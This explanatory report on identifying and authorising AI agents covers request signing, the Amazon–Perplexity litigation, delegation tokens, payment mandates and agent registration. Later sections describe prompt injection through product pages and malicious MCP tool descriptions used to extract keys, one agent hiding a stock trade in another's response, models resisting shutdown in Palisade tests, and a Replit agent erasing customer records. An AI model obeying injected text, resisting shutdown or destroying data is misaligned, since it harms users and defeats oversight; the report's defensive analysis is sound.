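Few agent products seem to have been signing requests in 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent systems. Only one of them, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, used any form of cryptographic request signing, according to Dalugoda (2026) in *HDP*. Dalugoda has a reason to stress the gap because he is proposing his own signing scheme, but he cites the index for the count.

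One in thirty is the share of products that sign their requests, so the signed share of agent traffic could be much higher than 3% if ChatGPT Agent made far more requests than the others. The count also doesn't measure how many websites check the signatures.

According to the draft, some agents still send an older format of the `Signature-Agent` line, so signing was in use before the September version. Developers have written implementations in PHP, Python, Ruby and Rust. Cloudflare also runs a demonstration server, but its test keys are published, so they can't identify anyone.

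Meunier and Major write that most web requests carry no signature, but they don't estimate how many are signed. A useful measurement would cover both the share of agent requests with valid signatures and the share of sites that act on them, because valid signatures can go almost entirely unchecked, as they did on Docker Hub. Cloudflare's and Google's involvement makes wide adoption more plausible, but it doesn't show that Google's agents sign their requests or that Cloudflare's customers check signatures.

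Signature checking could spread quickly if sites don't have to do it themselves. The draft allows a proxy, a server that handles requests before they reach a site, to check signatures on the site's behalf. A company that runs proxies for thousands of sites could turn on checking for all of them, much as PyPI's default settings added attestations to thousands of packages.

### Reasons to sign and reasons to hide

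A site can refuse unsigned requests, slow them down or reply with a request for a signature. But Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is a machine or is hiding anything.

A signing requirement is much harder to enforce on the web than in a package registry. Maven Central can reject every unsigned upload because everyone who uploads is a publisher. An online shop that rejected every unsigned request would turn away its human customers, whose browsers don't sign requests. The shop first has to work out which visitors are agents, and an agent that passes as a person avoids the requirement.

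Signing requests helps an agent when a site treats known agents better than unknown ones. A search engine's crawler, for example, may get access that the site denies to impostors using the crawler's name. If the site's owner doesn't want any agents, a signature only makes them easier to block.

### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon wants agents in its store to identify themselves and wants to decide which ones to allow. The two companies have been in court since November 2025.

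When a Comet user asks the agent to find something on Amazon, the agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's own browser then sends the requests to Amazon. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products weren't authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the agent.

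Amazon says it then set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 to keep Comet out of customers' accounts, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). In October, a lawyer for Amazon, Kaba (2025), accused Perplexity of intruding "covertly" and demanded that it stop, in *Demand to Cease and Desist*.

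Perplexity replied that login details stayed on users' own computers and that easier shopping would increase Amazon's sales, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Amazon has its own shopping tools, Rufus and Buy For Me, so it has a commercial reason to keep out competing agents even if they identify themselves as agents.

On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop Comet from making purchases on Amazon while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The order never took effect. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused it the following week.

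On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that the user was the one accessing Amazon, because the agent is a tool and not a person, and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals for using an AI browser.

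The court attributed the access to the principal, not the operator, but only under this law and a similar one in California, and on these facts. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable for the agent's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, concludes that no statute lets retailers bar agent traffic, which goes further than the ruling. A court might treat an agent differently if its operator contacts the shop directly.

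The ruling also didn't settle whether a shopping agent has to identify itself. The court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, which bind its customers. In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Comet's users. He also recalls that Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against a software company, RMG, even though, as he understands the murky facts, RMG's customers ran the software. Amazon might likewise succeed against Perplexity under a different law.

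On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

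The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see users' passwords. Amazon evidently recognised Muse without a signature, so agents that don't identify themselves can't always avoid detection.

Identifying itself might not have helped Muse either. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from the assistant, and Meta had refused. Constantin quotes an Amazon spokesperson who said shopping agents should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision about whether to take part. If an agent operated openly, Amazon could more easily enforce a decision not to take part. Operators have little reason to sign requests to a site that plans to refuse them anyway.

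The August ruling also gives operators a reason to send requests from the user's own device, which Ropes & Gray considers less likely to raise problems under the anti-hacking law. Signing is harder on the user's device, as it is for coding agents on developers' machines. If the operator put its private key in the browser, any user could copy it, so the operator would have to sign each request on its own servers or give each browser a separate key.

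## Credentials that record who authorised an agent

Delegation credentials would show which customer an agent is buying for and what the customer allowed it to buy, which signed web requests don't show. But many agents don't yet have credentials of their own and log in with a person's instead.

### Agents that use a person's login

The quickest way to let an agent read an employee's email is to give it her password, or the cookie that keeps her browser logged in. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) calls this the most pressing security threat to agent systems. The foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, cites examples from its members. Private equity firms let AI assistants use partners' logins to go through files and email before a merger. Insurance companies let agents decide claims while logged in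 as human adjusters.

When an agent shares an employee's login, the log shows only the employee. If the agent deletes a file because of an instruction planted in a document, the employee appears to have deleted it. An employee who deletes a file herself can also blame the agent. A shared login is worse in this respect than an unsigned commit, which leaves authorship open, because the log attributes the action to a specific person who may not have taken it.

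API keys cause a similar problem. An API key is a fixed secret that a program sends with each request. If several agents and developers share one, the log records the key but not who used it. NIST's blog post *Back to the Future* (27 August 2026) adds that people often leave such keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The OpenID Foundation wants companies to stop using API keys, but when it wrote to NIST in March 2026, most language model providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, still required one for direct access.

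Many developers also run agents on their own laptops, under their own accounts. These agents can open whatever the developer can, and other systems can't easily tell agent and developer apart.

Neither the OpenID Foundation nor NIST gives figures for how common this is. The foundation relied on its members' observations, and NIST on public comments and conversations with industry. Many of these people work on login systems, so they see the problem often and may also sell a remedy. Their explanation is still plausible, because identity teams told the foundation that they get days rather than months to connect an agent to company systems, and reusing an existing login is faster than setting up a new one.

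NIST concludes that, for consumers, the secure method will also have to be the easy one. The spread of attestations on PyPI supports this, since it most likely happened because trusted publishing was convenient.

### What a delegation credential contains

In 2025, Tobin South and colleagues proposed a replacement called authenticated delegation, in which the agent has its own identity and carries proof that a person authorised it. The scheme uses one token each for the user, the agent and the delegation between them, according to Enyioha's *Securing Agentic Systems with Authenticated Delegation*.

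*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, contrasts delegation with impersonation. An agent that impersonates its user looks just like her to the service it visits, whereas an agent with delegated authority shows both who it is and whom it is acting for.

Much of the technology already exists in OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service limited access to her account at another without revealing her password. For example, a printing company can use it to fetch photographs from a customer's online album. South finds that OAuth works well for agents inside one company while the user is present, but less well when agents work across organisations, continue after the user has left, or serve several people at once.

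This invented token would let the assistant buy the coffee filter. It uses field names from existing OAuth standards and omits the signature.

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "act": {"sub": "https://assistant.example/session/93"},
  "aud": "https://shop.example",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "purchase",
    "item": "coffee filter",
    "quantity": 1,
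    "max_total": "30.00 EUR"
  }],
  "iat": 1796468100,
  "exp": 1796469000,
  "cnf": {"jkt": "t8Rw..."}
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The login service that issued and signed the token |
| `sub` | The customer, under an account number |
| `act` | The agent acting for her, here one session of the assistant |
| `aud` | The only shop that should accept the token |
| `authorization_details` | What she allowed |
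| `iat` and `exp` | The token is valid from 10:55 to 11:10 UTC on 5 December 2026 |
| `cnf` | A hash of the key that the agent must prove it holds |

The customer logs in and presses a button, and the login service, not the customer, signs this token stating that she approved. The shop therefore has to trust the login service, much as Windows users have to trust a certificate authority. The shop may also need the login service's help to find out who customer 4821 is.

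Deciding which login services to trust may be harder than agreeing on a token format. The OpenID Foundation blames many of today's risks on makeshift lists of approved parties, manually registered keys and unsigned descriptions of services. It recommends a shared framework in which recognised authorities sign this information, and offers its own standard, OpenID Federation, as an example.

The foundation also wants systems to refuse a request if they can't complete these checks, and warns against silently falling back on saved keys. This is the opposite of Web Bot Auth's rule. Refusing protects better against a thief, but a brief outage at one authority could stop every agent that depends on it.

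Even a correctly signed token may not record what the customer meant. South points out that clicking a button is a clear instruction, whereas an agent may have to interpret a voice message or a long email thread. The customer might have said "get me a new filter, nothing too expensive". If the assistant turned that into a 30-euro limit and she approved it without reading it, the token records the assistant's interpretation as her decision.

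The `act` field can identify an operator, a product or a single session. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes a unique, short-lived identity for each agent, because ordinary login systems are designed for long-lived human accounts and an agent may serve many users at once. Such an identity would help an investigator find the right session log, but somebody has to keep a record of which identity belonged to which session, because the identity will have expired long before anyone examines a dispute.

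### One request that passes through two agents

Suppose the assistant can't find the filter and asks for help from a parts finder, an agent that another company runs. The parts finder finds and orders the filter. What the shop can learn depends on how the parts finder gets access.

| What the parts finder uses | Who appears in the shop's log | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's password | The customer | Both agents |
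| The assistant's token | The customer and the assistant | The parts finder |
| Its own token | The parts finder | The customer and the assistant |
| A new token, issued in exchange for the assistant's | All three | Nobody, if each exchange records the earlier agent |

The OpenID Foundation describes a longer version of the third case, in which a request passes from a person to her own agent, then to a specialised agent, and then to an outside service. The service may receive the identity of only the last agent in the chain.

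An OAuth extension called token exchange makes the fourth case possible. The parts finder sends the assistant's token to a login service and receives a new one that names the customer, the parts finder as the current agent and the assistant as the earlier one. This works only if the login service is available at that moment and recognises the parts finder, and if the shop trusts the login service. One company can arrange this for its own agents, but it is much harder when the assistant, the parts finder and the shop belong to three companies.

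In practice, the record of who authorised an agent can be lost the first time one system passes a request to another. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which originally had no way to authenticate anyone. It has since adopted OAuth, but South found in October 2025 that the standard didn't yet settle how an MCP server should log in to a service such as Salesforce or GitHub when an agent asks it to change something there, and developers often write their own code for this. Some servers also let any program register itself, which leaves them with a large number of anonymous clients.

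The parts finder should also receive less authority than the assistant. If the assistant may read the customer's past orders and spend 30 euros, the parts finder perhaps needs only the permission to spend. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes tokens whose permissions an agent can narrow before passing them on, but which nobody further down the chain can widen. The cryptography enforces the limits but doesn't choose them. Some systems choose permissions by matching them to the task's description, and that matching may depend on a model's judgement.

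Zhou and Zhang also warn that permission for one step doesn't cover the next. An agent may be allowed to read a document but not to send it to an outside service for processing, even if both would help finish the same report. A single token that authorises the agent to "prepare the report" doesn't specify whether it can send the document out, so the agent might pick whichever tool works.

Cancelling a task is also hard. If the customer changes her mind, the assistant may stop while the parts finder carries on, or an order may already be queued. VERA, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, keeps a map of who has delegated to whom, so that a user can withdraw a single delegation. If two people have independently authorised the same agent and one withdraws permission, the agent keeps the access that the other still allows. For this to work, every service must consult an up-to-date map, which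 is again easier inside one company.

Recording who authorised a shared agent is even harder. An agent in a team's chat channel may take instructions from five people with different permissions. South found no popular protocol that supports this, so a token that names one user may be misleading when the group made the decision.

### A record that travels with the task

Human Delegation Provenance (HDP), the scheme that Dalugoda proposed in March 2026, keeps the whole chain in one token that the agents pass along:

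1. When a person approves a task, the issuer creates a token with her identity, her instruction in ordinary language, some limits and a session number. The issuer then signs it.
2. Each agent that handles the task adds an entry with its name, the time and a summary of what it is about to do.
3. A new signature covers that entry and everything before it.
4. Anyone who receives the token checks the signatures, the expiry time, the number of entries and the session number.

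The recipient doesn't have to contact a server. Dalugoda estimates that checking ten entries takes less than two milliseconds and that the token is 4 to 8 kilobytes, so speed and size shouldn't be obstacles.

In the first version, the issuer's key signs every entry, so the signatures show that the issuer recorded the parts finder's involvement, not that the parts finder took part. The agents must either all hold the issuer's private key, in which case any of them could forge the entire record, or ask the issuer for each signature, which makes the chain depend on a server after all. Dalugoda plans to give agents their own keys in the next version.

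An agent may also be able to leave itself out of the chain. Changing an entry in the middle invalidates every signature after it, but the published checks don't seem to catch an agent that drops the last entries, because the shorter chain still has valid signatures. The parts finder could pass on a token that ends with the assistant, and the shop couldn't tell that anything was missing.

HDP also works better for agents that already share a system than for parties with no prior connection, because the recipient has to know the session number, which the issuer and the agents' software agree on in advance. A shop that has never dealt with the issuer wouldn't have that number.

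HDP has no list of cancelled tokens. Instead, tokens expire after 24 hours by default, though Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes for sensitive work. An incompatible rival proposal, the Intent Provenance Protocol, requires agents to check a central registry before every action. This lets users cancel a task almost immediately, but a registry outage could stop every agent that uses it.

When Dalugoda's paper came out, HDP was an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force that no working group had adopted. Web Bot Auth is further along, but it addresses an easier problem because it leaves out delegation.

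### Approving one particular purchase

Payment schemes can tie the customer's approval to a specific order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. The shop signs the contents and price of the basket, and the customer then signs a "cart mandate" for that basket with a key on her device. If she won't be there when the agent buys, she can sign an "intent mandate" beforehand with conditions such as a maximum price. The shop can keep the mandate in case she later disputes the order.

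An intent mandate is weaker evidence than a cart mandate. It shows that the customer allowed a purchase of this kind, while a cart mandate shows that she approved this filter at this price.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, builds on signed web requests. It focuses more on helping the shop recognise an approved agent and the customer it acts for than on recording the customer's approval of a basket.

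Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) set out a more detailed design for company payments in *Provable Authority*. They work at ChainIT, which sells identity and payment services. They argue that the underlying problem is older than AI agents. For example, a finance director may release a payment under an authority that the company has since changed. A colleague may approve one set of details on screen while the bank receives another. Two payments sent at the same moment can each pass a spending check even though their total exceeds the limit.

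Suppose the coffee machine belongs to an office, and the office manager lets an agent buy supplies for up to 30 euros a week. ChainIT's design would handle an order for a 24-euro filter roughly like this:

1. The office's records state which agent may buy, for what purpose, from which suppliers, up to what amount and until when.
2. The agent proposes the order. Software combines the supplier, amount, currency, account and other details and computes a hash.
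3. The software checks the order against the office's current rules and sets aside 24 euros of the weekly limit.
4. If the order is within the limits, it goes ahead. If it involves a new supplier or a higher amount, a person has to approve that exact hash with a fingerprint or face scan.
5. The software issues a credential that works once, for this order only, and the payment service uses it up when it pays.
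6. The system stores a record of the decision and the result.

Each step prevents a particular problem. If someone raises the amount from 24 to 240 euros after the approval, the hash no longer matches. A thief who copies the credential after the payment can't reuse it. A second 24-euro order in the same week fails because only 6 euros remain. The agent never holds the account's password or final payment authority, so it can't skip the checks by paying directly.

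The design doesn't establish that the filter fits the machine or that the agent chose a fair price. It also depends on software from ChainIT or a partner at the point of payment. Blackburn and colleagues describe an architecture but give no results from companies that have used it.

Zhou and Zhang describe a similar system from academic research, called SUDP, in which a separate program holds the user's passwords and keys. The user approves a standard description of an operation, and the program carries out exactly that operation. The agent can request the operation but never sees the credentials.

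None of these records determines who pays for a disputed order. Blackburn and colleagues leave responsibility to the law and to contracts among the companies involved. A signed approval would probably help the shop in a dispute with its customer. Shops therefore have a reason to support such schemes, and customers have a reason to read what they approve.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST hasn't set any rules for agents' credentials. In the February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked for advice on a demonstration project, in which NIST would build working examples from commercial products and publish a guide to them. They suggested three uses for agents inside companies: helping staff with everyday tasks, analysing security information, and writing and releasing software.

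Booth and colleagues treated logging as part of the problem, asking how to record an agent's actions and intent so that nobody can alter the record. They also proposed tracking where an agent's instructions and data came from. Unlike a credential, that could help explain why an agent placed an odd order.

Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) is the summary of a conference talk on 10 November. It says that NIST received more than 600 formal responses, and it still calls the project "planned".

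In its August post, NIST argued that companies could already do much of this. It listed existing standards for identifying programs, limiting tokens to one service and describing permissions in detail, along with newer ones for passing those permissions from one agent to the next. It also warned companies not to abandon old lessons about passwords in the rush to deploy agents. NIST promised a follow-up on principles for lasting designs and published it on 27 October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

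Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that in September NIST and CISA finished guidance for federal agencies and cloud providers on issuing, checking and revoking tokens. The guidance covers tokens in general, so it should benefit agents wherever a provider follows it.

NIST started with agents that companies run themselves, which are easier because a company can give each agent an identity and configure its own systems to check it. A shop can compel a stranger's assistant only by refusing to sell to it. NIST acknowledges that consumer agents are harder, and that work by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, on tying an agent's credentials to its user is at an early stage.

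### Stolen tokens

Someone who steals an agent's token can look like that agent. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a sales chatbot owned by Salesloft, to get into customer databases that companies had connected to it. According to Kolhe (2026), in *Identity and Authorization*, the tokens had stayed active for months after the work they were issued for had ended, and the attackers compromised more than 700 organisations.

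Naming the user and the agent in each token wouldn't have prevented this. An ordinary token works for whoever presents it, so the thief's requests would have been logged as the chatbot's, and perhaps as made for a particular employee. The added detail can make such a false attribution more convincing.

Shorter lifetimes would have helped more. Members of the OpenID Foundation have seen companies store four-month tokens for their agents, and the foundation recommends that most tokens expire within minutes. A thief who copies a four-month token on its first day can use it for about 120 days, compared with 15 minutes for the token in the coffee-filter example.

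If an agent works on a long task overnight, its short-lived token will expire before it finishes, so it needs a way to get new tokens while the user is asleep. Developers usually solve this with a second, longer-lived secret, which is then more valuable to an attacker than the token.

A token can also be tied to a key, as in the example's `cnf` field. The agent has to sign each request with the matching private key, so a thief who finds only the token in a log can't use it. NIST says this would prevent many thefts. It wouldn't stop an attacker who controls the agent's computer, because that attacker can use the key too.

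The TanStack attackers did something similar when they hijacked the project's release workflow instead of stealing an upload token.

### Manipulated agents with valid credentials

An attacker who can mislead the agent doesn't need to steal its token. Suppose the attacker hides text in a product page telling shopping agents that only a 29-euro "premium" filter fits this machine. The assistant orders it. The token is genuine, the shop is the right one and the price is under 30 euros. Every log entry is accurate, as the provenance was for TanStack's malicious releases.

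The text can also come from the agent's own tools. MCP servers describe their tools to the agent in ordinary language, and a malicious server can provide a description that causes the agent to hand over secrets. The OpenID Foundation cites a tool that offered a random fact of the day and behaved normally at first, but later changed. In tests, the security company Invariant Labs used such tools to extract login keys and configuration files from the AI applications Claude Desktop and Cursor.

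Other agents are also a source. Kolhe mentions an attack, disclosed by the security research team Unit 42, in which one agent hid a stock trade inside a routine response to another.

Zhou and Zhang argue that a system should separate information from authority. An agent may look up where to send a report in a company directory, but the system shouldn't accept a document the agent happens to read as approval for a new recipient. People make this distinction easily, but an agent receives its user's request and a stranger's web page in the same stream of text, so the software around it has to track where each piece came from.

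Delegation records can reveal some manipulation. In Dalugoda's scheme, an action without a matching entry should raise suspicion. But agents write the summaries in their own entries, so a manipulated agent can add a genuine entry with a misleading summary, as Dalugoda concedes. The scheme also records the user's limits without enforcing them, so another program has to compare the order with what the user asked for.

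Tight limits do more to contain the damage. An agent that can spend 30 euros at one shop in the next 15 minutes can lose at most 30 euros, whatever it reads, while an agent with an employee's full login can delete everything she can. Limits also help with ordinary mistakes. Kolhe reports that a coding agent made by Replit erased 1,206 customer records in seconds. A read-only credential would have prevented that, whatever the cause.

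Narrow limits are harder to set for open-ended work. A customer can say in advance what a filter should cost, but a developer who asks an agent to find out why a program is slow doesn't know which files the agent will need. If she allows access to too few, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more.

### People who approve every request

Asking a person to approve each important step can guard against manipulation and vague instructions only if she reads the requests. South expects users to face thousands of requests as agents multiply, and to start approving them by reflex. NIST compares this to attacks in which a criminal who has someone's password keeps sending login prompts to their phone until they approve one to stop the prompts.

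Neither gives figures for how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them. Login prompts are a reasonable comparison, but they probably understate the problem. People have at least some reason to suspect an unexpected login prompt, whereas an agent's requests come from a tool they chose, while it is doing something they asked for.

Reflexive approval also makes the log weaker evidence. The log will record that the customer approved the order, and the shop may rely on that in a dispute, even though she may not have known what she was agreeing to. A fingerprint scan makes it more certain that she was the one who approved, but it doesn't show that she read the details.

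Prompts can also be used to steal credentials. MCP lets a server ask the user for more information during a task, and NIST warns that a server could use this to request their password. The protocol's documentation advises against asking for sensitive information this way.

Several designs aim to reduce how often the user is asked for approval. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves the agent's planned steps at the start. ChainIT's design asks only when an order goes beyond the limits already set. Janus, one of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey, applies the user's standing rules first and passes the remaining cases to an assistant that can consult her. Other systems in the survey use her earlier choices to predict what she would allow.

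All of these save her attention by having her approve more at once. South points out that this conflicts with giving an agent only the access it needs, because nobody knows at the start exactly what it will need. With predicted approval, the user may never have even considered the action. Logging such an action as "approved by user" would repeat the mistake of the shared login, so the log should distinguish her choices from those the software made for her.

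## Proposals to register agents to a legally answerable party

A delegation token can show that customer 4821 approved an order, but customer 4821 may be an account that somebody opened with a throwaway email address, and a shop can't sue an account. Several proposals would register agents so that a victim or a court could trace an agent's action to a person or company that is legally responsible for it.

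### An ID for each running agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made an early proposal to give each instance of an AI system its own ID, much like an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the aircraft's maintenance and incident history.

The ID would contain a unique identifier and information about the agent. For a first version, they suggested a description of the system, a list of incidents involving it, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created. They thought the user's identity might belong in an ID only when the stakes were high, for example if a company's agent controlled critical infrastructure.

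The links between instances are for cases where one agent starts others. Suppose a user tells an agent to run a phone scam, and it creates several more agents to make the calls. The telephone company records each agent's ID. When victims complain, the police take those IDs to the companies that run the agents, follow the links back to the first agent and find the user's account. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably do the same by tracing network addresses, so IDs might only save time. A user could also break the link by copying the text of one session into a new one by hand.

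Operators have little reason to add IDs unless somebody asks for them. Chan and colleagues expected demand from governments investigating fraud, online services handling abuse, and businesses that wanted to deal only with trusted agents. For example, a bank could require an ID for large transfers, and a website could limit the number of requests from agents without one. Chan and colleagues recommended experiments rather than a universal requirement, and wanted agents without IDs to keep some access.

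An ID of this kind can be traced only to the operator's account records, which may not identify anyone. A later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), still lists as open questions when an ID should link to the user's identity and how to avoid the known problems of certificate authorities.

### Why agents are hard to count

Investigators may also struggle to identify which agent acted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's AI and sends cheap open-source agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. An agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it, and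 the open-source agents no longer exist.

It isn't clear how many agents are in this story. The 17 copies started out identical but had different tasks and histories. Agents from different companies may cooperate so closely that they behave like one. A long-running agent can receive a new model, new instructions and new memories until nothing of the original remains. Other agents exist for only a few minutes. Two agents can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and researchers can't yet read those goals reliably from a model's internals.

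Arbel and colleagues distinguish between "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity connects an agent's action to a human. Thick identity picks out a group of AI systems that pursue the same goals, so that the law can penalise that group directly. They think the law will need both, because an agent may cause harm that even a careful owner couldn't have foreseen, and penalising the owner would do little to prevent such harm.

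The article compares the problem to a pair of twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. Shutting down one copy of an agent may likewise be no penalty if the agent treats its other copies as itself. There is some evidence that having other copies affects how current models respond to shutdown. In tests by Palisade Research, which the article cites, models that already resisted being shut down did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy.

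A shop seeking compensation needs only thin identity. The case for thick identity is more speculative because it assumes that groups of agents will have stable goals and respond to legal penalties much as companies do.

### How an A-corp would fix responsibility

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. It would work like this:

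1. The owner registers the A-corp, and a public registry records its owner and its public keys.
2. An AI manager receives the master private key.
3. The manager gives other agents tokens with narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100.
4. A shop or bank checks an agent's credentials against the registry before dealing with it.
5. If something goes wrong, investigators trace the token back to the master key, the A-corp and its owner.

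The law would treat anything done with the A-corp's keys as the A-corp's own act. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside their job, but an A-corp couldn't argue this about an agent using its keys. A court would only need to know whose keys 17 copies had used, not whether they were one agent or 17.

The article argues that A-corps would also produce thick identity over time. A manager would share important powers only with agents that had the same goals, because others would waste the A-corp's money. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money for the computing power their agents need. The argument is plausible for agents that plan well, but an A-corp could harm many people before going bankrupt.

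### Stolen keys and owners who can't pay

If a thief copies an A-corp's master key and orders €50,000 worth of computers, the proposed rule would attribute the order to the A-corp. The shop would then have somebody to sue, and owners would have a strong reason to protect their keys. But the records would lead to another victim, the A-corp, and not to the thief. The same usually happened with signed malware on Windows.

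Arbel and colleagues mention revoking a stolen token but make no exception for what a thief does before anyone notices the theft. Noticing could take a long time, as it often did with stolen Windows keys. The law could excuse owners who prove a theft, but the shop would then bear the loss, and an owner who regretted an expensive order would have a reason to claim that someone had stolen the key.

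Finding the right owner doesn't guarantee that the victim will be paid, either. The article favours limited liability, under which owners can lose what they put into the A-corp but usually not their other property. If an A-corp with €500 causes €50,000 of damage, the victim might recover only 1% of the loss.

Courts can sometimes make a company's owners pay personally, for instance if the owners gave it too little money or used it to hide fraud. Owners who order an agent to do something illegal would also remain liable. But the victim would have to sue, which achieves little if the owner is penniless or abroad. A criminal could pay someone with no assets to register as the owner, much as other criminals have used shell companies to get Windows certificates.

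Businesses could protect themselves by refusing to deal with poorly funded A-corps. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never gets that choice.

Another answer is to require collateral before an agent acts, as *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes. A deposit could cover small claims without anyone having to find the owner. But the amount is hard to set. A deposit that covers an order for the wrong coffee filter won't cover a hospital's computer failure, and one large enough for a rare disaster would exclude most small users. Compulsory insurance might work better for large risks, if insurers can estimate them.

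### Binding an agent to a verified person

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, try to make a stolen key less useful. They point out that a thief with an agent's key can run a different program and still produce valid signatures. Their system therefore also checks which program is running and who is operating it.

After proving her identity to an approved institution, the user can register on a blockchain, a shared public record, without publishing her name. She then registers her agent under an identifier computed from its program, its settings (which include measurements of her face) and her own user identifier.

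The system relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data that went into it. When the agent deals with a shop, it proves three things:

1. **The operator's face matches.** The device takes a picture and converts it into 128 numbers, and the proof shows that they are close enough to the stored ones.
2. **The settings match.** The agent's current settings are the ones its owner registered.
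3. **The registered program ran.** Each step followed correctly from the one before, and any reply from an outside AI model really came from that provider's server.

The face check uses a standard measure of similarity. If **a** is the new list of numbers and **b** is the stored one, the proof shows that

(**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|) ≥ τ

The left side is 1 when the two lists are proportional and gets smaller as they diverge. The threshold τ sets how close they must be. The shop learns that the face passed but doesn't see either list. It separately checks a signed credential stating what the user allowed.

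Making the proofs is slow. On an Apple laptop-class computer, the face proof took 15 seconds, the settings proof 31 seconds and each step of the task about 40 seconds. A three-step task took about 2 minutes 43 seconds, although checking the final proof took less than a tenth of a second. That may be acceptable for the paper's example, buying a laptop, but not for an agent that makes hundreds of requests.

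The proofs also depend on outside data being genuine. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their proving system can't verify this by itself, so they add a check on the AI model's replies. Their main description has no similar check on the camera, so someone who controlled the device might be able to submit the stored face measurements as if they had just come from a live person.

The proofs also do not show that the agent did what its user wanted. If the registered program follows instructions hidden in a web page, it has still run correctly.

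The user still has an ordinary private key, which she uses to sign permissions and register agents. Under the registration process the paper describes, a thief with that key could apparently register another agent under her identifier, using the thief's own program and face. The registry could prevent this by requiring the face to match the person the institution originally checked. Even then, the registry would depend on the institution's checks, which could fail as Microsoft's did with Fox Tempest.

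### What governments have asked for

In August 2026, Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system covering AI agents as well as people and devices. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) calls this a "digital birth certificate". Cossa said the government had no such system across its agencies, and his office planned to begin testing tools that autumn.

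His main concern was that an agent may need a lot of access to work independently, whereas agencies had been trying to give each user as little as possible. Like NIST's planned project, the system is meant for an organisation's own networks, and an ID that controls access doesn't determine who would compensate an outsider.

Existing laws cover parts of the problem. The EU's AI Act can require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but Chan and colleagues note that people may still not know which one. The Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers identify themselves, but an agent's manufacturer often isn't the party that sent it to make a purchase.

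Many US states let people set up a limited liability company without disclosing its owners, so tracing an agent to a registered company may not reveal who owns the company. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise organisations partly governed by software. Arbel and colleagues see those laws as a precedent for A-corps, but their proposal would require owners to be identifiable.

These proposals would eventually make registration compulsory for agents that take significant economic actions. Businesses would have to check agents' credentials, much as banks check their customers, and could share liability if they didn't.

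### What registration could reveal about people

Registering agents could make it easier to track the people who use them. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries that services could link what a person does through different agents. Someone might use agents to look for affordable housing, manage an illness and find a new job. If all those agents carried the same identifier for their owner, the services they visited could combine their records of that person's activities.

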